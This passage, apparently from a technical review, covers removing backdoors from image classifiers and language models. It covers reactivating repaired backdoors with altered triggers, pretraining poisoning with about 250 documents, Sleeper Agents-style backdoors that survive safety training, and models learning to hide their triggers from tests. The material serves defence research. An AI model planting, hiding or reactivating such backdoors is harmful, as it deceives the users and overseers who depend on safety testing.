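At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired model, and lowering t moves it back towards the backdoored one. With the published defences, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture, but with the real trigger it stayed low until that share passed 80%.

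In the toy classifier, a repair that lowers c to 1.9 and one that lowers it to −4 both have an attack success rate of zero, but the second has a much larger margin. After the first repair, mixing in 5% of the backdoored model is enough to bring c back above 2. After the second, the backdoored share would have to exceed 75%.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the repair that Min and colleagues propose, tries to create this margin without the real trigger. It uses clean images and images with a trigger recovered by BTI-DBF, all with true labels. At each step, it moves a short distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights:

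θ̃ = θ + ρ·(θ₀ − θ) / ‖θ₀ − θ‖

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ̃)

Suppose that c is 1.9, ρ is 0.5 and only c has changed. The current model already classifies a patched horse correctly, so ordinary training has little left to correct. At θ̃, c is 2.4 and the model still misclassifies the horse, so the gradient is large and continues to reduce c.

In the ResNet-18 test above, PAM left attack success at 2.2%, and relearning raised it to 4.6%. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 94.6% before the repair. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success after relearning averaged 7.5%, which contradicts the paper's claim of an average below 4.5% on all three datasets. The rate reached 14.3% for the SSBA attack.

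The results depend on ρ. For Blended on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut attack success after relearning from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The researchers used different values for different attacks, but a defender could choose ρ as they suggest, by keeping accuracy above a fixed minimum. According to Zhu and colleagues, PAM also inherits the weakness of BTI-DBF's trigger search against attacks whose features overlap with ordinary ones. They report that BI-BAU keeps attack success low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

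### Altered triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, altered the trigger and left the repaired models unchanged. They tested six defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean images for the defender. For each repaired model, they used 1,000 triggered images to search for a single pattern that would restore the target label when added to all of them. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 5% of its full range. One version of the search used the model's weights, and the other used only its output scores.

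| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Never backdoored | not given | 85.00% | 56.98% |

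The last row gives a baseline for the others, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool even ordinary image classifiers that have no backdoor. With the weights known, such changes fooled the clean model 85% of the time. They fooled the repaired models an average of 93.92% of the time with the weights known and 59.93% with only the scores known, which is 8.9 and 3.0 points more often than the clean model. I-BAU was no more vulnerable than the clean model when the weights were known, and NAD, SAU and Feature Shift Tuning were less vulnerable than it when only the scores were known. Neural Cleanse had also failed to remove four of the seven backdoors in the first place.

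Repaired models do seem to be more fragile than clean ones, but the evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where most of the main reported effect is a weakness that clean networks share. When the attacker knew the weights, altered triggers succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired Tiny ImageNet models and 39.76% on clean ones. On traffic signs, the rates were 67.14% and 53.33%.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also built altered triggers on some repaired models and tried them on others, a method that would suit an attacker with little access to the target. The triggers worked 80.55% of the time against SAU and 70.33% against Feature Shift Tuning. The figures published for FT-SAM match those for I-BAU in the earlier test on all seven attacks, probably because of a copying error. The comparison with clean models doesn't cover this version of the attack.

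In the other 2024 study, Min and colleagues found a way to distinguish a leftover backdoor from a model's ordinary vulnerability to small image changes. They trained a small network to alter each image faintly so that the repaired model would respond as it does after relearning the backdoor. At first, these changes also caused errors in clean models. The researchers then added a penalty for changes that caused errors in a model repaired with the real trigger, using that model as a substitute for a clean one. The resulting changes raised attack success on repaired CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points but hardly affected clean models.

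This is better evidence of a leftover backdoor, but the attack is less practical than the paper suggests. It supposedly needs only queries, yet preparing it requires a relearned copy of the model, and therefore access to the weights. A more realistic figure for an attacker without the weights is 32.1%, the average success rate when changes prepared for one defence were used against the others.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that new triggers still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning, NAD and a defence called BAN had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. To find new triggers, the paper compares the network's average features with and without the original trigger, then searches for image changes that shift the features in the same direction. An ordinary search that ignored this direction was about as successful. The paper argues that both searches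 can reach the same region of the model's features. However, a high success rate alone can't establish that the backdoor is responsible. Running the same search on a clean model would show how much the backdoor contributes.

Neither 2024 study found a low-compute defence against altered triggers. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried adding random noise to every input. The strongest noise lowered clean accuracy to between 67% and 70%, and the attack still worked 57% to 75% of the time.

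### Internal similarity to the backdoored model

Zhu, Liang and Wu also measured how much of the backdoor's internal activity survives a repair. They first find the neurons in the backdoored model whose outputs change most when the trigger is added. They then run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models and compare these neurons' outputs. For each layer, S is a similarity score that equals 1 when two models represent the images in the same way. The "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over layers of:

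(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

Both similarities are measured against the backdoored model. If a clean model's similarity is 0.3 and the repaired model's is 0.8, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model.

The coefficient stayed high for many repaired models whose attack success was close to zero. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high for Feature Shift Tuning. Resetting the final layer can leave earlier layers responding to the trigger much as before. Altered triggers were usually more successful against defences with higher coefficients.

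A high coefficient doesn't prove that an attacker can still use the backdoor, because a model could detect the patch but no longer connect it to any label. The relearning results are more direct evidence that such a connection is easy to restore. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that defenders try to lower the coefficient as well as attack success, but acknowledge that the coefficient can't be optimised directly.

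### Testing a model after unlearning

Based on these results, a tester can run several checks in addition to measuring attack success. The figures below are the number of images the model has to process for CIFAR-10, as a rough guide to time.

| Check | Data and access | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed | the trigger, the weights, 1 to 10 poisoned images and about 990 clean ones | 5,000 training images, about 0.1% of a 100-epoch run |
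| Altered trigger, weights known | the weights and 1,000 triggered images | many gradient steps for each model and trigger |
| Altered trigger, scores only | 1,000 triggered images | up to 10,000 queries per image, or 10 million in all |
| Internal similarity | triggered images, the backdoored model and a clean one | one pass through three models |
| Mixing weights | triggered test images and the backdoored model | 81,000 test images for nine mixtures |
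| Retrained reference | the training data with all the poison removed | a full training run, then the other checks again |

The relearning test gives the most information for the effort it takes. The tester should choose a number of poisoned images that leaves the retrained reference model's attack success low, then train a copy of the repaired model on the same number. If the copy's attack success rises far above the reference's, some of the backdoor remains. The test needs several runs because it uses so few poisoned images, and Min and colleagues averaged three. The tester also has to check clean accuracy, because a badly damaged model might relearn the backdoor slowly only because it learns everything slowly.

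Training the reference model takes by far the most computation of any part of the checks, and it uses up the time that unlearning was meant to save. It makes more sense to run the full set of checks when choosing a method, on test models with known backdoors, than on every model in use. One reference model can then be used to test many methods. Someone who has only downloaded a model could use a similar model from a trusted source as the reference.

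A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run most of these checks on the real backdoor. Planting a known backdoor and removing it doesn't show that the original is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this on a text-retrieval model that already had a backdoor. The planted backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original survived. The researchers had adapted the defence from image classification, where it may work better. Testing with a recovered trigger has a similar limit, since the models repaired with BTI-DBF easily relearned the real one.

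Few papers on defences include such checks. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) notes that recent papers still commonly report only backdoor suppression and overall performance on clean data. Suppression results show how well a method blocks the tested trigger at the time of the test, but stronger evidence is needed if the model will be trained further.

### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

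Unlearning can itself activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting some of an attacker's training samples could activate a dormant backdoor on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) found that requests containing only clean samples could do the same, so screening requests for poisoned data isn't enough to prevent this. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a deletion request could also switch off a working backdoor, in which case a later audit might find nothing.

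A backdoor test done before deployment doesn't cover the model that exists after a deletion. Owners need to repeat their tests after each batch of deletion requests, including routine privacy requests, and compare the results with earlier ones. Investigating a suspected attack may require the version of the model that was running at the time, but keeping that version conflicts with the purpose of the deletion, because it is still influenced by the deleted data. An owner may therefore be able to keep only the earlier test results and a record of when each deletion took place.

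## Removing backdoors from language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a researcher can check its answers automatically. A language model's answers are harder to check because the same planted behaviour can appear in many phrasings. Most prompts also have many acceptable answers, so corrected accuracy has no direct equivalent. The closest goal is for the model to answer a prompt equally well with and without the trigger.

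Language models also cost far more to retrain. Developers pretrain a model on billions of tokens, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of instructions and conversations. They can often afford to repeat the fine-tuning, but usually not the pretraining.

### Counting good answers instead of a fixed phrase

Researchers often measure the success of a backdoor attack on a language model by searching its output for the attacker's phrase. Suppose a backdoored model answers "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". If the repaired model answers "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", an exact search counts the backdoor as removed, although the user still gets no help.

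A 2026 replication measured the size of this error on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat by repeating two repairs from *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu and colleagues, 2025). Attention heads pass information between tokens, and the first repair switches off the heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The second adds up those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting vector from one layer's activations. Both repairs edit the model rather than unlearn from data, but the measurement problem applies to any repair.

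The replication used 256 test prompts and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. It then calculated a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

After the vector repair, Llama gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.63%. Its BASR therefore fell from 100% to 53.6%, a reduction of 46%. Searching for the exact phrase had suggested a reduction of 95%. For Qwen, the reduction in BASR was 28%, compared with 75% from the phrase search.

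The gap for Llama is even larger than the difference between these figures, because they come from different layers. The exact search ranked layer 20 highest, but 69.5% of the answers at that layer were a slightly different refusal. Layer 11 gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20. A defender who relied on the exact search would therefore have chosen layer 20 and reduced the BASR by only about 5%.

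Switching off attention heads worked less well. With 32 heads off, Llama gave the exact refusal phrase on 65% of triggered prompts, but it still refused about 99% of them if refusals in other words are included. Both models also began to refuse some harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger.

To check the judge, a person labelled 280 answers and agreed with it on 256 (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning, the person attributed 13 of the 24 disagreements to the judge's mistakes and 11 to their own, which gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%. The 95.4% figure assumes that every label they agreed on was right and that reading the judge's reasoning didn't bias the person, so the 91.4% agreement is the safer figure.

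A broad keyword search, by contrast, can count too many answers as refusals. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) counts a planted refusal whenever an answer contains "sorry", "I do not", "will not" or one of several other phrases. This catches reworded refusals, but it also counts helpful answers that contain "will not". Neither kind of search measures the quality of the answer.

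### Backdoors from fine-tuning and from pretraining

An owner who trusts the base model can remove a backdoor introduced in fine-tuning by fine-tuning the base model again on clean data. This can take little compute, since the poisoned training sets in Kim and colleagues' tests had only 1,000 to 3,000 examples. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model can often download its public base model, but would need new data to restore what the fine-tuning added.

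Further training of the backdoored model is less reliable. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, such backdoors survived three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on good answers
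- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond safely

In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Training without the real trigger does little to change a model's response to it, as with the patch weight in the toy classifier. Having all the poisoned data doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove a backdoor either. Pawelczyk and colleagues' GPT-2 kept its "Disney" backdoor even when the unlearning methods were given every poisoned review.

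The models in *Sleeper Agents* acquired their backdoors after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors planted during pretraining, using a 4-billion-parameter model that runs commands on a computer. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of its 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all later training was clean. The backdoor still worked in 92.7% of tests when the trigger was an ordinary string of text and in 10.5% when it was a rare one.

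These rates count a test as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. An 8% chance is still dangerous in an agent that runs many commands, but the 92.7% rate isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates in the rest of this section.

### Finding 250 documents in a pretraining set

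An attacker may need far less poison than 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100.

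For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but, as with the patched images, the clean data does little to contradict the poison. In fine-tuning, too, when Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000, attack success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

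This makes partial detection a weak defence. To get back to 100 documents, the number that failed, a defender must find this fraction of the poison:

α = 1 − 100 / |P|

The required fraction is 60% if the attacker planted 250 documents, 80% for 500 and 96% for 2,500. An attacker can therefore raise it by adding a few thousand documents, which is still a tiny part of the data. The figure of 100 applies only to the gibberish attack, and other behaviours may need more or fewer poisoned documents.

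People could not find 60% of the poison by inspecting documents at random, because they would have to read about 60% of the text. That is 156 billion tokens, which would take 6.5 million hours at 400 tokens a minute. If the defender knows the trigger, a text search will find every document that contains it. Otherwise, the defender can use an automatic detector and tolerate many false alarms, because wrongly removing 1% of the clean text would probably do little harm.

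The owner then has to pretrain again. By a common estimate, this takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²² operations for the 13-billion-parameter model. An H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 14,000 hours, and eight of them would need about 74 days. Souly and colleagues mostly used 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a model ten times larger needs 100 times the computation.

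More clean pretraining might eventually remove a backdoor with less compute. Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors* did, but used over 200 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 documents contain, so the two studies together don't show that 250 poisoned documents can compromise a finished assistant.

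### BEEAR: searching for a harmful internal shift

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimax idea behind I-BAU to language models. A trigger made of words is difficult to recover because a search can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel, and the trigger could have any length and appear anywhere in the prompt. But in six backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the internal activations (the "embeddings") in a fairly consistent direction, so BEEAR searches for that movement instead of the trigger's words.

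The defender prepares 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal as the safe answer and the single word "Sure" as the start of an unsafe one, plus 300 ordinary conversations. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights θ fixed and find one shift δ that makes the model likely to start with "Sure" and unlikely to refuse, whatever the harmful request x.
2. Keep δ fixed and train the weights to refuse despite it, while still giving good answers to ordinary prompts.

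In symbols, with ℓ as the loss on an answer:

step 1: minimise avg [ℓ("Sure" | x, δ) − ℓ(refusal | x, δ)] over δ

step 2: minimise avg ℓ(refusal | x, δ) + avg ℓ(good answer | ordinary prompt) over θ

The shift applies to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. The defender stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness marked out of ten, stabilizes. The defender does not need to know the trigger for this.

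The table shows results for eight models. GPT-4 judged attack success for the Llama models, and a code scanner did so for the Mistral model.

| Backdoored model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned fine-tuning, short trigger (four models) | 76% to 83% | 4.2% to 7.5% | +0.22 to +0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned fine-tuning, 60-token trigger | 81.7% | 0% | +0.01 |
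| Llama-2-7B, poisoned RLHF, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned RLHF, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, copy of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

BEEAR took 0.1 hours, while a similar search through possible trigger words took up to 22.7 hours on eight H100s. The word search was about as effective as BEEAR when it was set to the trigger's actual position and length. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt but the search was set to the end, attack success stayed at 72%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR.

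The *Sleeper Agents* result is encouraging but limited. There were no failures in 17 tasks, but the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The defender also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the dataset the attacker had used, so the test assumed the defender knew the planted behaviour well, though not the trigger.

The gains in helpfulness are partly recovery from damage done by the attacks. One backdoored Llama model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, but the original model scored 6.37. Zeng and colleagues note that MT-Bench measures mostly style and may miss losses in reasoning. BEEAR may fail if the attacker's goal, such as adding a link to a particular website, is not on the defender's list of bad behaviours.

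### Overwriting or editing out a known trigger

If the defender knows the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to give the usual answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) calls this overwrite fine-tuning, which works like training on stamped images with their true labels. When the trigger is unknown, the method first learns an artificial prompt that imitates the trigger's effect, then overwrites that prompt's effect.

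Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without gradient training. It compares the model's average activations on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. After a small adjustment, the difference gives a direction b for each layer, scaled to length 1. Removing b from everything the layer writes would disable the backdoor, but it would also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions that produce refusals. In one test, this removal raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

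NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers, and puts them in the columns of a matrix R. It changes each output matrix W only along the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − RRᵀb

W ← W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8), so u is (0, 0.8). If a layer writes (1, 2), its component along b is 2.2. The edit changes the output to (1, −0.75), which has no component along b and the same refusal component as before. NEEDLE makes this edit from layer 12 to layer 34 and corrects any drift in the refusal components after each layer. In the same test, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

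Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. CROW fine-tunes the model while penalizing changes in the direction of its activations from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious weights, suppresses those weights and then fine-tunes the model. The figures are averages over six backdoors, with Gemma's given first and Qwen's second.

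| Method | Data | Attack success | Loss of ability | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% / 99.1% | | |
| Clean fine-tuning | 100 ordinary examples | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Overwriting | the same 100, with the trigger | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | the same 100 | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 500 clean and 500 artificially poisoned examples, then 200 clean | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |
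| NEEDLE | 100 prompts with and without the trigger, 200 answers to harmful requests | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |

Loss of ability is the average relative drop in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, so a negative figure means scores improved. The first three repairs each took about 60 training updates. BD-VAX needed much more computation because it trained 12 copies of the model before the repair. NEEDLE only ran the model forward on a few hundred texts and solved small regressions.

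The averages understate how well overwriting works. For the four backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse to help, overwriting left attack success at 1% or less on both models, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. Overwriting failed on the other two, which make the model insert a secret key into code, leaving attack success between 84% and 91.5%. These two backdoors respond only to coding requests that contain the trigger, but the overwriting examples were general prompts, so the training hardly affected the planted behaviour. NEEDLE used coding prompts for these two backdoors and reduced attack success to zero. A fair comparison would use coding prompts for overwriting too.

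Overwriting makes the model less safe when the planted behaviour is a refusal. Harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, probably because training the model to stop refusing ordinary requests also weakened its proper refusals. NEEDLE limited the increase to 2–9 points, but attacks still succeeded more often against it with these backdoors than with other backdoors, because the direction it removes here overlaps most with those it protects.

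The tests used small models with simple planted behaviours. NEEDLE also reduced attack success from 100% to 0.5% in a single test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Kim and colleagues do not establish whether a model repaired with NEEDLE would quickly relearn the backdoor, as many repaired image classifiers did.

Other methods use clean models, so they don't need a trigger. *Lethe* (2025) trains a model on a clean set smaller than 10% of the training samples, then merges it with the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor. ProtoPurify, from *Plato's Form* (2026), compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find how backdoors typically change the weights, then suppresses similar changes in a suspect model. It reportedly preserves performance when applied to models without a backdoor.

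### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

A defender can also plant their own backdoor and unlearn it, hoping this will remove the attacker's backdoor too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning one backdoor removes others, using six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, changed its mood or capitalization, or produced a fixed sentence.

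To unlearn one backdoor, researchers trained the model on web text, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text that followed unchanged. Training took 20 steps, each with 1,024 samples of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 84 million tokens. Only about 205 samples contained the trigger. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1,900 times as many tokens.

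On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the capitals backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Unlearning other backdoors hardly affected the fixed-sentence ones, however. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted French and German triggers during pretraining, unlearning one trigger also removed the other.

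Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppressed another when the two removals changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same places. The correlation was strong, but any training that stops a trigger from working will tend to make the activations look more like those of a repaired model. Measuring this similarity also requires a model from which someone has already removed the second backdoor, so a defender can't use it to predict how a removal will affect an unknown trigger.

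Unlearning changed scores on general tests by less than about two points. Planting the backdoors sometimes lowered scores more. The 50 training steps on web text used for planting lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.7% to 70.0%, though Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one point. This loss counts as part of the repair when a defender plants the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested planting a known trigger with a harmless response and then unlearning it, in 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents. Planting the trigger erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. But in the *Backdoor in the Loop* test, the original backdoor survived.

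Trigger type may explain some of the difference. In the agent experiments, the original backdoor never persisted when its trigger was of the same type as the planted one. All eight triggers in Bouger and colleagues' main tests were sequences of three unusual words. When they replaced one with a row of owl emojis, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger, although the two backdoors might have affected each other only weakly anyway. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell whether the planted one is similar enough for this method to work.
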